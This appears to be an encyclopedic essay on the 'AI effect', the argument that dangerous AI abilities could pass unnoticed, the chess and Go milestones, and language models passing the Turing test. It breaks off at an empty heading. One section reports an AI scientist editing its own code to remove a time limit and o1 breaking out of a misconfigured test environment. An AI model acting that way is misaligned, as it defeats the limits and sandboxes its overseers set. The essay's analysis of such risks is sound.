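# Shifting Standards of Machine Intelligence and the Risk of Unnoticed AI Thresholds

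## The argument that AI could cross a threshold unnoticed

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Computer scientists have complained about it since about 1970, for most of that time because it denied researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) credit for their successes. Some writers on AI risk have since argued that if people always find a reason to say that machines fall short, nearly everyone could still be saying so when machines reach a dangerous level of ability, and nobody would take the precautions needed.

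### Early statements of the AI effect

The best-known version comes from Larry Tesler, a computer scientist who worked on early user interfaces. Most readers met it in Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), which gives "Tesler's Theorem" as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." In *CV*, a page on his website, Tesler says his words were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." The difference matters a little because Hofstadter's wording is about the label for a research field, while Tesler's is about intelligence itself. Tesler explains that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so for them whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something else.

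Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, described the same habit in her book *Machines Who Think*. In a passage reproduced in The Daily Omnivore's *AI effect* (2013), she recalls that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics replied that it wasn't thinking. She called it an "odd paradox" that other fields adopted working programs as ordinary tools, which left AI researchers with the problems they had not yet solved. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that once researchers figure out a piece of intelligence, it stops being magical and people say that it is "just a computation".

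By the early 2000s, there were many examples to support the complaint. Prospect's *There's more to AI than meets the eye* (2002) listed software that read handwritten postcodes, scheduled airport logistics and spotted card fraud for nine of the ten largest American credit-card companies. All of it had once been AI research, but the public didn't think of it as AI. In *Winning car needs no driver* (Boyd, 2005), Brooks said, "People just don't notice it."

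All of this testimony comes from people in or close to the field, who had an interest in its reputation, and none of them measured how often standards move. It also isn't always clear that a standard did move. Marvin Minsky, one of AI's founders, praised Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, but added, as Boyd reports, that no program showed "the resourcefulness of a 2-year-old". Minsky could fairly say that the goal had not changed and that chess had turned out to be a poor test of it, even though his remark sounds like shifting the goalposts. The founders had taken up chess, speech and translation in the hope that these separate problems would point the way to a general theory of machine intelligence, and according to Prospect, no such theory had appeared.

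The all-round ability that Minsky found missing is now called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. No agreed definition or test exists. The physicist Mark Gubrud, who introduced the term in 1997, defined it as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can stand in for human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists his definition among many others. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that generality and level of skill are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, were general but barely articulate. So someone who cares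 about breadth can date AGI years earlier than someone who cares about skill, even if both have their facts right.

### From intelligence to danger

In September 2024, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, extended the pattern from intelligence to danger. His Astral Codex Ten post *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* starts with two incidents. In the first, an "AI scientist" built by the Japanese startup Sakana to write computer science papers could not finish a paper within its time limit, so it edited its own code to remove the limit. In the second, OpenAI's testers asked the company's o1 model to break into a protected file, but a mistake in the test setup put the file out of reach. The model got into a misconfigured part of the host computer and started a new environment that contained the file.

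Both incidents seem less alarming once the details are known. Sakana's system worked by showing a language model an error and asking for a fix, so when the error was "out of time", the model removed the timer. OpenAI's testers had told a model to hack and had left a security gap. Alexander argues that people in 2010 would have named exactly these behaviors as signs of a dangerous AI: deceiving users, doing what nobody programmed, editing its own code, and hacking its way out of a test. By 2024 AI had done each of them in some form, and each time the details made it seem boring. His fear is that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it", not that people will see something scary and ignore it.

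He offers three explanations of why machines never seem to count as intelligent, and accepts all of them. Mimicking intelligence may be easier than anyone expected, human pride may forbid calling a machine intelligent, or intelligence may always turn out, on close inspection, to be search, statistics and pattern matching. He leans towards the last, but it applies poorly to danger. Explaining a chess move can remove its mystery, and perhaps its intelligence, but a break-in does the same damage even if it consists only of search.

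Written out in steps, the argument looks like this:

1. Each time a machine passes a test of intelligence, people raise the standard for real intelligence.
2. So AI always seems to fall short, however much it improves.
3. Some level of ability is dangerous, whatever people call it.
4. People take serious precautions only when they think that real AI has arrived.
5. So AI can pass the dangerous level without anyone taking precautions.

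The argument shows at most that AI could cross a threshold unnoticed, not that it is likely to. Step 2 does not follow from step 1 alone, because ability could still overtake a rising standard if the standard rises by too little. The argument depends mostly on step 4, which is a claim about how institutions behave and cannot be established by anecdotes about checkers, however many there are. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay on why AGI will have no fire alarm is the best-known attempt to argue for a similar claim.

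### A worked example

Suppose that a single number could measure ability, that the standard for "real" intelligence is always 15 points above what machines can currently do, and that danger begins at 35 points.

| Step | Ability | Standard | Reported shortfall | Past the danger level of 35? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 25 | 15 | No |
| 2 | 20 | 35 | 15 | No |
| 3 | 30 | 45 | 15 | No |
| 4 | 40 | 55 | 15 | Yes |

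A person who follows only the shortfall sees 15 every time and concludes that nothing has changed. But ability passes the danger level of 35 between the third and fourth steps, when the standard is 50. In general, the shortfall gives warning in time only if the standard is no higher than the danger level when ability reaches that level.

Freezing the standard would help only if it were frozen at the right level. An observer who kept the first standard, 25, would raise the alarm one step before the danger. Keeping the second would raise it on time, because that standard happens to equal the danger level, 35. An observer who kept the third, 45, would raise the alarm one step late, despite having a fixed, public threshold.

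Benanti's *Our crisis in the face of the thinking machine paradox* suggests how a standard could climb from 25 to 55 without anyone remarking on it. New models follow one another so quickly that people compare each with the version from a few months before, and no longer with the old limits of the technology. Benanti's example is GPQA Diamond, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare AI systems) made up of hard science questions. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 38.8% on it and GPT-5 scored 85.7%, yet people were only mildly surprised. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports a guess by the writer's friend that most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike or better. Those people would be judging by the first standard, like the observer who kept it fixed.

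Gradual change can hide the crossing of a threshold even when the standard stays fixed. Brain Lenses' *Ord Clouds* retells an analogy about climbers who can see from the valley exactly where a cloud sits on the mountain. As they climb, the haze thickens and they can't see as far, but no single step takes them from clear air into cloud. In *The term AGI is almost useless*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the same image for AGI, calling the concept a "fuzzy cloud" that worked well enough while everyone was far away from it.

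The example's biggest simplification is that it rates AI with a single number. Todd stresses in *Do we already have AGI?* that AI is superhuman in some respects and subhuman in others, which an average would conceal. A system might score 60 at breaking into computers and 5 at folding laundry. This unevenness makes the argument easier to believe in one way, because people can point to a real weakness, such as laundry, when they say that AI falls short. It also points to the remedy, which is to test the ability that could do the harm instead of asking about AI in general.

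### Two meanings of "asymptotic"

In mathematics, a curve is asymptotic to a line if the distance between them shrinks towards zero. The constant gap of 15 is not asymptotic, because the two run parallel. Suppose instead that the gap halved at each step: 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25. Two quite different histories would produce those figures.

| Step | Gap | Ability, with a standard fixed at 30 | Ability, with a moving standard | The moving standard |
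|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 5 | 25 | 20 | 25 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 27.5 | 30 | 32.5 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 28.75 | 40 | 41.25 |

If the standard is fixed, ability levels off without passing 30, so it never reaches a danger level of 35 and a relaxed attitude is correct. If the standard moves, ability climbs by 10 at every step and passes 35. "AI is getting closer to human intelligence but never quite arrives" describes both cases equally well, though the people who say it often seem to have the first in mind. Only measuring ability on a fixed scale can distinguish the two. The GPQA Diamond scores are a small piece of such evidence. The questions did not change between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the rise in scores came from changes in the models.

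### Kinds of threshold

Much of the confusion comes from the word "threshold", which is used for several different things. A definition of intelligence, such as a definition of AGI, determines what the term applies to. A dangerous ability is something a system can do in the world, whether or not anyone has described it. It becomes a capability threshold when a developer or a government describes it in advance and says that extra safeguards are needed at that point. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives an example from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the ability to carry out AI research autonomously is a reason for stronger protection. A trigger is a rule that makes an action follow automatically once somebody judges that AI has crossed a threshold.

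AI could cross one of these four lines without crossing the others. It could meet a definition of AGI without threatening anyone. It could acquire a dangerous ability that no policy mentions, or cross a capability threshold that triggers no required response, so that the company records the result and continues as before. Sometimes people link two of the lines, as Microsoft and OpenAI did when they wrote a contract under which a declaration of AGI changes what each side may do. The five-step argument runs from a definition of intelligence to a trigger, and step 4 is the claim that in practice the definition serves as the trigger.

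### Four ways to miss a crossing

"Unnoticed" needs the same treatment, because a crossing can go wrong in at least four ways.

There may be no agreed standard for human-level AI, so people could look at the same model and disagree about whether it qualifies. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) answers yes, and criticises sceptics who fall back on a new hypothesis each time AI succeeds. Todd says AGI has clearly not arrived, if it means a system that employers would prefer to a human for almost any job.

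Even when people agree on a standard, they may have no adequate way to measure it. *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb, whose explosion left no doubt that its builders had succeeded. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. That definition describes the state of an economy, so no laboratory test of a model could show that it had been met. Tests of behaviour are easy to run, but they give developers an incentive to build systems that beat the test.

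A developer sees its own models before anyone else does, so it may measure an ability and keep the result private. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such secrets last, because hundreds of thousands of AI specialists work in private companies. But they doubt only that a company could keep a lasting lead over rivals, and a few months of secrecy could be enough to matter for safety.

People may also notice that AI has crossed a threshold and still not act. Alexander imagines a future in which "everyone knows" that AI systems sometimes try to copy themselves across the internet, but treats it as one more chore for cybersecurity staff. The result would be the same as if nobody had noticed.

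### Replies

Critics have attacked nearly every step.

- Against step 1, standards often change for good reasons, because a machine that passes a test by a cheap trick has shown something true about the test.
- Against step 2, the pressure now runs the other way as well: Musser observes that the leading AI companies, which used to watch the field push the boundary back, are trying to collapse it.
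- Against step 3, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that danger comes from power, meaning what people allow a system to do, and that no level of capability by itself takes control out of human hands.
- Against step 4, safety does not depend on the word "intelligence", since a developer can test for a specific ability and add safeguards without any opinion on whether the machine thinks.
- Against the whole approach, false claims of arrival do harm too: Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, describe the term as a vague promise that helps technology companies escape accountability while they collect investment and public money.

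The reply to step 4 is the most damaging to the argument as written. If governments and developers do tie their precautions to specific abilities, a shifting standard for real intelligence won't affect those precautions. That leaves a narrower worry about whether they measure those abilities properly, disclose the results, and act on them.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Alexander that nobody will know when AGI has arrived. They conclude from this that AGI is not a milestone, and that a company's announcement of it should change nobody's plans. Yet they make an exception for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their own successors, and call for early warning systems to detect it. Narayanan (2026) keeps that exception in *What will be left for us to work on?*, where he says his framework holds unless such a discontinuity occurs.

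### What to ask of each case

Whether thresholds really do slip by is a question about particular events, from a chess match in 1997 to the automation of AI research now under way. Four questions apply to each of them:

1. Did anyone fix the threshold in advance?
2. Who knew that AI had crossed it, and when?
3. Could outsiders see the crossing?
4. What action followed?

The "when" in the second question matters as much as the "who". In the worked example, anyone who measured ability at the fourth step would have found the right answer, but half a step too late.

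## Chess and Go: tests of intelligence dropped after machines passed them

Chess is the standard example of the AI effect. Some people expected that a machine would need something close to general intelligence to beat the world champion, but when Deep Blue did so in 1997, hardly anyone credited it with general intelligence. Much the same happened with Go in 2016. The two machines won in very different ways, and those differences determine how much of the change of mind was justified and how much was a refusal to accept an unwelcome result.

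### What Hofstadter expected

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter guessed that programs might someday beat anyone at chess, but that "they will not be exclusively chess programs". He thought they would have general intelligence and the moods that go with it, so one might turn down a game because chess bored it and suggest talking about poetry. The computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that the guess seemed far-fetched even in 1979.

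Hofstadter was only speculating when he suggested that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, but the claim was specific enough to be proved wrong. If a program beat everyone at chess and could do nothing else, then chess did not require general intelligence and had always been a bad test of it.

### How Deep Blue won

Deep Blue won by searching. For each legal move, it worked through the opponent's possible replies, its own answers to those, and so on for six or more steps. It then scored the final positions and chose the move that led to the best score. According to The Dish's *An Architect of A.I* (2013), an extract from a profile of Hofstadter, it could evaluate up to 330 million positions a second, while the champion, Garry Kasparov, could evaluate only a few dozen before moving. *A Self-Learning Evolutionary Chess Program*, by Fogel, Hays and colleagues,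 gives the figure as 200 million, on 32 computing nodes with eight specialised chips each.

The scoring rule came from people. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how programs of this type work. Experts choose features of a position that matter, such as the pieces each side has left, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. Each feature gets a weight, and the score is the weighted sum:

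score = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

The program also saves time with alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot affect its choice of move. Once it finds one reply that refutes a move, it doesn't need to examine the other replies.

Chess suits this approach because a typical position has only about 35 legal moves. Looking six steps ahead means examining roughly 35⁶, or 1.8 billion, positions. At 200 million positions a second, that takes about nine seconds, even without pruning. So a fast enough machine with a decent scoring rule can play superb chess, but almost none of what makes it good at chess would help it with anything else. Silver and colleagues write that such systems cannot be generalised to other problems "without significant human effort".

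### How people reinterpreted the chess result

Davis wrote his review after Kasparov won an earlier match, in 1996. He already considered Hofstadter's prediction disproved, because Deep Blue could beat almost anyone and was based on "the narrowest possible principles". It had no concept of strategy and could not have answered the question "What is checkmate?"

But Davis then argued that, in a deeper sense, the match proved Hofstadter right, since Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working out where the program was weak. Even if a later program overcame that too, he wrote, the essential point about the value of abstraction would remain. This looks a lot like moving the goalposts in advance, because Kasparov's win counted in favour of the theory but a future loss would not count against it. In Davis's defence, he said this before Deep Blue won and gave a reason that anyone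 could check.

Hofstadter later said in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" In his view, the program explained nothing about how people play or how Kasparov understands a chessboard. That is a fair complaint from someone who studies human thought, and he had distanced himself from mainstream AI for this reason long before 1997. But part of his 1979 guess was that only a generally intelligent program could play that well, and that part was wrong whether or not Deep Blue explained anything about human play.

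Game researchers disagreed about what the win meant for their own field. Fogel and colleagues credited fifty years of steady progress in computer chess mainly to faster hardware and straightforward software optimisation, rather than to anything that deserved the name "artificial intelligence". In *A Gamut of Games*, Schaeffer (2001) credited hardware too, but also major algorithmic insights and a better understanding of each game, and he called the work one of AI's most visible successes. They agree about most of the facts but disagree about whether clever work on one game counts as progress in AI, which is close to the dispute over the label that McCorduck described.

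### How AlphaGo won

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A typical position has about 250 legal moves. Looking six moves ahead means checking about 240 trillion positions, which would have taken a machine as fast as Deep Blue two weeks for a single move. Games are also longer, lasting around 150 moves compared with 80 in chess. Nobody knew how to write a good rule for scoring positions, either. A chess player who is a queen down is usually losing, but you can't judge who is ahead halfway through a game of Go by counting stones.

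The London company DeepMind, which Google owned, got round both problems with neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from millions of adjustable numbers that training tunes on examples. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe how they built AlphaGo:

1. They trained a "policy network" on 30 million positions from games on an online Go server. For any position, it gives a probability that an expert would play each legal move. It picked the expert's actual move 57% of the time, and the best earlier result was 44%.
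2. They had the network play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted it so that moves from won games became more likely. This is reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of games.
3. They trained a "value network" to estimate from a position alone who would win. When they used whole human games, it memorised them, because neighbouring positions differ by one stone and share the same result. So they generated 30 million new positions, each from a separate game that the improved policy network had played against itself.
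4. During a match, AlphaGo used both networks to guide a search.

The search is called Monte Carlo tree search. It plays out many possible continuations and spends most of its effort on those that look promising. At each point it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Q is the average result of that move so far, P is the probability that the policy network gave it, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. Suppose the policy network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B a probability of 0.1. After five tries of A and none of B, the bonus for A is 0.6/6 = 0.1, and the bonus for B is 0.1/1 = 0.1. If their average results are also equal, the two moves now have the same score, so the search will soon try B. The search therefore tries some unlikely moves, but only after it has tried the likely ones more times.

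AlphaGo's search scores each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a quick playout to the end of the game. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move that the search tried most often.

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, a feat people had thought was at least a decade away. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1, according to a timeline from the University of Alberta.

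Much of AlphaGo's strength came from its learned networks. Without any search, the version of its policy network trained through self-play won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong Go program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. Silver and Hassabis (2016) note in *AlphaGo* that Deep Blue searched thousands of times more positions than AlphaGo did.

### How general was it?

Silver and Hassabis thought the most important thing about AlphaGo was that it was not an expert system with hand-written rules. They hoped to use the same methods one day for problems such as climate modelling and disease analysis. They were describing their own product, but within two years DeepMind had tested part of the claim.

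The test was AlphaZero, a simpler version of the algorithm that started from random play and was given only the rules of each game. With the same settings for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), it learned to beat the strongest available program in each. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, a leading program of Deep Blue's type, after four hours of training, and then played 100 games against it without losing. Those four hours involved a lot of computation, since DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors to generate the practice games.

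| | Deep Blue (1997) | AlphaGo (2016) | AlphaZero (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it judges a position | Features that people chose, with tuned weights | Networks trained on human games, then on self-play | A network trained on self-play alone |
| Positions searched | About 200 million a second | Thousands of times fewer than Deep Blue | About 80,000 a second in chess |
| Knowledge specific to the game | Rules and a large stock of expert chess knowledge | Rules, human games and the symmetries of the Go board | Rules |

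The training method was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. Hofstadter's guess was therefore a little closer to the truth in 2017 than in 1997, because the best chess player in the world now came from a method that was not exclusively for chess. The trained program itself was still exclusively for chess and could not discuss poetry.

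### The first explanation: people learned something

Yudkowsky's essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" gives the best argument that people were right to think less of chess as a test of intelligence after 1997. We don't know in advance how much intelligence a task requires, or how easily it can be done with a shortcut, so machines will tend to succeed first at the tasks whose difficulty we most overestimated. If AI does something impressive early, the task was probably easier than it looked.

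This holds even if people's estimates are right on average. Suppose everyone rates five tasks at a difficulty of 50, but the true difficulties are 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80. As machines improve, they first pass the task at 20, which people overestimated by 30 points, and then the task at 35, which people overestimated by 15. Someone who says each time that the task was easier than people thought will be correct both times.

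By the third task, though, this excuse is no longer true, because people had judged that task's difficulty correctly and had underestimated the difficulty of the last two. Someone used to saying that each task a machine solves was easier than it looked will keep saying so when it's false. The selection argument is strongest for early successes and gets weaker as the list of unsolved tasks gets shorter, so it is less reassuring now than it was in 1997.

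The argument can also be written as a calculation. Suppose that before the match you think there is a 10% chance that general methods exist that are good enough to win at chess and do many other things, and, independently, a 20% chance that narrow search is enough to win at chess. A machine wins if either is true.

| General methods exist? | Narrow search is enough? | Probability | Does a machine win? |
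|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 2% | Yes |
| Yes | No | 8% | Yes |
| No | Yes | 18% | Yes |
| No | No | 72% | No |

A win rules out the last row and leaves 28%. General methods exist in 10 of those 28 points, so your estimate should rise from 10% to about 36%. Then you learn that the machine used narrow search. Only the two rows where narrow search is enough remain. They total 20%, and general methods exist in 2 of those 20 points, so your estimate should return to 10%.

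An observer would see you get excited about a machine's victory and then lose interest on hearing how it worked. People complain about this behaviour when they describe the AI effect, but here it is correct at every step. The lesson was about chess. Your confidence that narrow search is enough to win at it went from 20% to certainty.

The figures depend on the assumptions. If you had thought there was an 80% chance that narrow search would be enough, the win would have raised your estimate of general methods only to about 12%, and you would have had little to take back. Davis, who found Hofstadter's guess far-fetched from the start, was presumably in a similar position.

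The independence assumption is the weaker one. Narrow search won partly because computers had become fast, and fast computers help general methods too. Suppose narrow search has a 40% chance of being enough if general methods exist and a 20% chance if they don't. Learning that it was enough then leaves the estimated probability that general methods exist at 18% instead of 10%. So anyone who dismissed Deep Blue as mere hardware should have asked what else the hardware would make possible. Faster hardware later helped make AlphaZero possible, which used thousands of processors.

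AlphaGo is harder to dismiss in this way. Yudkowsky thought its win showed mainly that existing AI techniques went further towards generality than people had expected. It also made him think that the human brain's learning abilities were less special than he had supposed. But he added that anyone could still claim that Go had turned out to be easy for narrow methods, as people had rightly said of other tasks before.

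### The second explanation: people want to stay special

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin began their research at Stanford when AlphaGo was beating the top Go players. Santoro recalls that people who talked about it "often seemed defensive", and that the conversation would drift to what AI couldn't yet do (Simmons, 2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*). Monin kept hearing that the latest advance was only mimicry and pattern matching, from people who overlooked how much humans learn by imitation.

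To test whether this was a reaction to a threat, Santoro and Monin (2023) ran five studies with 5,111 participants. They started with a list of 20 human attributes. Ten were things AI could also do to some degree, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, holding beliefs and feeling love. In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article on either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human.

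People who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential than people who had read about trees. Further studies examined whether the cause was thinking about something non-human in human terms, or participants' guesses about what the researchers wanted to hear. In the last study, just mentioning advances in AI was enough to produce the effect. Santoro and Monin give the direction of the change but not its size in their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. A consistent shift of a fraction of a point on a rating scale would be psychologically interesting but would only weakly explain how a society treats AI.

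Santoro and Monin expected people to downgrade the attributes that humans share with AI, but people didn't. Participants who had just read about AI still considered logic as essential to being human as the others did. The usual story about chess is that people demoted it once a machine could play it, whereas Santoro and Monin found that people keep the old requirements and give more weight to the ones that machines have not met. They called this finding the "AI Effect", although it concerns what makes someone human rather than what counts as intelligence.

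How much a trait matters to being human is also a different question from what AI can do. You could read the article, decide that love matters more to being human than you had thought, and also raise your estimate of how well AI will write software or break into computers. The ratings don't show whether participants underestimated AI, let alone whether they would have opposed precautions.

Simmons reports that, in preparatory work, Santoro and Monin asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were on each of 20 attributes. The respondents rated humans higher on all of them, including doing computations and remembering things. They may have understood those phrases broadly, but if they meant them literally, they were underestimating machines at tasks machines had done better than humans for decades.

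Later studies have examined related reactions but have not repeated the experiment with the trees. In four experiments with 1,708 participants, *Defending humankind* (2023) found that people considered the same artwork less creative when it was labeled as AI-made, especially if they believed that only humans can be creative. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, describes a similar, persistent bias against writing that people think came from AI. Kleinert (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that AI was better than people at creating a feeling of closeness, but only when participants thought they were dealing with a human.

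These results are better evidence of evasion than the experiment with the trees, because the work stayed the same and only the label changed. They are still not conclusive, because people value a painting partly because somebody meant something by it, and it isn't irrational to feel less close to a program than to a person. Thinking a chess move weaker after learning that a computer played it would be much harder to excuse.

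Some evidence points the other way. In *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*, the developmental psychologist who writes as pilyoung describes a study in which people who had seen what ChatGPT could do began to question whether the human mind was unique, both in what it can do and in what it can feel. Santoro and Monin collected their data before ChatGPT made such systems familiar, and they wonder whether regular users still feel threatened. So retreating to what seems uniquely human is one common reaction to AI, but it may no longer be the usual one.

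### When is it reasonable to drop a test?

People had good reason to drop chess as a test of general intelligence. Chess was supposed to detect an ability that would also show up in other tasks, and anyone who looked at how Deep Blue worked could see that it had won without that ability. The same reasoning would justify dropping any test if we can say what it was meant to indicate and show that the machine passed without it. It helps if the person who drops the test also names a replacement that no machine has yet passed, since otherwise nobody can tell whether any result would satisfy them.

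Comparing people's reactions to Deep Blue and AlphaGo is a fairly good way to check their motives for dismissing each result. Anyone judging by the methods should have discounted Deep Blue heavily and AlphaGo much less, because AlphaGo's method was more general and its trained network played well even without search. A critic who dismissed Deep Blue as "just search" in 1997 and AlphaGo as "just pattern matching" in 2016, with equal confidence and no change in what they expected from AI next, was probably not using the method as evidence at all.

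A researcher could test this directly by telling two groups that a machine has passed some difficult test, describing a narrow method to one group and a general method to the other, and asking both what AI will be able to do in five years. If people are learning, the forecasts should differ between the groups. If the forecasts depend mainly on how strongly people believe in human uniqueness, and hardly on the method, that would be good evidence of evasion. A simpler test would be to ask people before a match to write down what a win would mean, which would leave them less room to revise their reasons afterwards.

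The selection argument is a good reason not to infer from a chess victory that AGI is close, but it is no reason to discount the ability the machine has demonstrated. Although that ability matters little when it is chess, it matters a great deal when it is carrying out break-ins like the one Alexander described.

### Who knew, and what they did

Beating the world champion at chess, or a top professional at Go, was a threshold fixed in advance, and about as clear as any AI has had, because the rules determine who wins. However, people never settled what a win would mean. Hofstadter had published a guess, but nobody had agreed to be bound by it.

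In chess, everyone knew the result as soon as the match ended, but in Go the public found out later. The University of Alberta timeline dates AlphaGo's match with Fan Hui to October 2015 and describes it as secret. DeepMind announced the result on 27 January 2016, so for about three months a single company knew that a machine could beat a professional, while outside experts still thought this was ten years away. Nothing dangerous depended on the result, and DeepMind had good reason to publish it, but the case is a clear example of a developer knowing before the public that a machine had crossed a threshold.

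Once the results were out, outsiders could easily see that machines had crossed these thresholds. They could replay the games, and DeepMind's papers explained the method in enough detail for people to argue about how general it was.

No safeguard or policy depended on the chess or Go result, so there was no agreed action to take. Some people, including Yudkowsky, changed their minds. DeepMind stopped training its program on human games, removed the Go-specific parts, and applied it to chess.

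## The Turing test: a threshold passed with little public reaction

In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test of machine intelligence that used conversation because it can turn to almost any subject. A chess program, by contrast, can beat every human player and be useless at anything else. The Turing test became the best-known threshold in AI. Language models passed a standard version of it in 2025, with little public reaction.

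### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to answer, with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's questions in writing. The man tries to pass as the woman, the woman tries to help the interrogator, and the interrogator guesses which is which. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the version that later became standard, a machine and a person both try to convince the interrogator that they are human.

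Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling the machine from the human after five minutes of questioning. He also expected that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He thought people would become more willing to say that machines think, which is the reverse of the AI effect.

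Turing replied to people who grant that machines can do many things but insist that they will never do X. His examples of X included having a sense of humour, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new. He wrote that people seldom support such claims and are mostly generalising from the machines they have seen, which were ugly and built for one narrow purpose. Those machines are a poor guide to machines with far more memory. His reply removes a reason for saying "never", although it doesn't show that a machine will do X.

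Turing added that describing how a machine might do one of these things won't impress anyone, because people think the method, whatever it is, must be "really rather base". He was describing the AI effect about twenty years before Tesler's remark, and before any machine had done the things on the list.

One supposed disability was that machines cannot make mistakes, so an interrogator could identify one by its perfect arithmetic. Turing answered that a machine playing the game would get sums wrong on purpose. In one of his sample exchanges, the witness waits about 30 seconds, then adds 34,957 and 70,764 and gets 105,621, which is 100 too low.

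### The 2025 experiment

Earlier chatbots did badly. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Loebner Prize, an annual contest held from 1991 to 2019, offered a $25,000 silver medal for fooling half the judges in a three-player game, and that no program ever won the medal. *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025) recounts that in 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced 33% of judges at an event at the Royal Society in London that it was human. The press reported a pass, but the chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave it an excuse for odd answers. The organisers also treated Turing's 70% as a pass mark, although he had offered it as a forecast.

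*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) persuaded many more people. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, first published it as a preprint in March 2025. They recruited 126 students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted on a split screen with a person and an AI system for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 rounds, with a median of eight messages each.

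They tested GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows hand-written rules. They included ELIZA to check whether the interrogators could spot a weak program. If the interrogators had just guessed, every system would have scored about 50% and looked indistinguishable from a person, so a pass would have meant little.

The basic prompt told the language models to convince the interrogator that they were human and gave them some background, such as recent news. Jones and Bergen also tested GPT-4.5 and LLaMa with an added persona of an introverted 19-year-old who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had picked this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator chose the AI system as the human.

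| System | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human nearly three times out of four. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Jones and Bergen don't think this undermines the result, because every program needs instructions, and a person wrote ELIZA's too. But it does mean that passing depended on the prompt as well as the model. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out how to do so.

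The figures also show that Turing's forecast was modest. Overall, interrogators picked the right witness more than 70% of the time only against ELIZA and GPT-4o. Prolific participants were right 73% of the time against ELIZA, so a program from the 1960s came within three points of the 70% Turing had forecast for about 2000.

### Longer games and better judges

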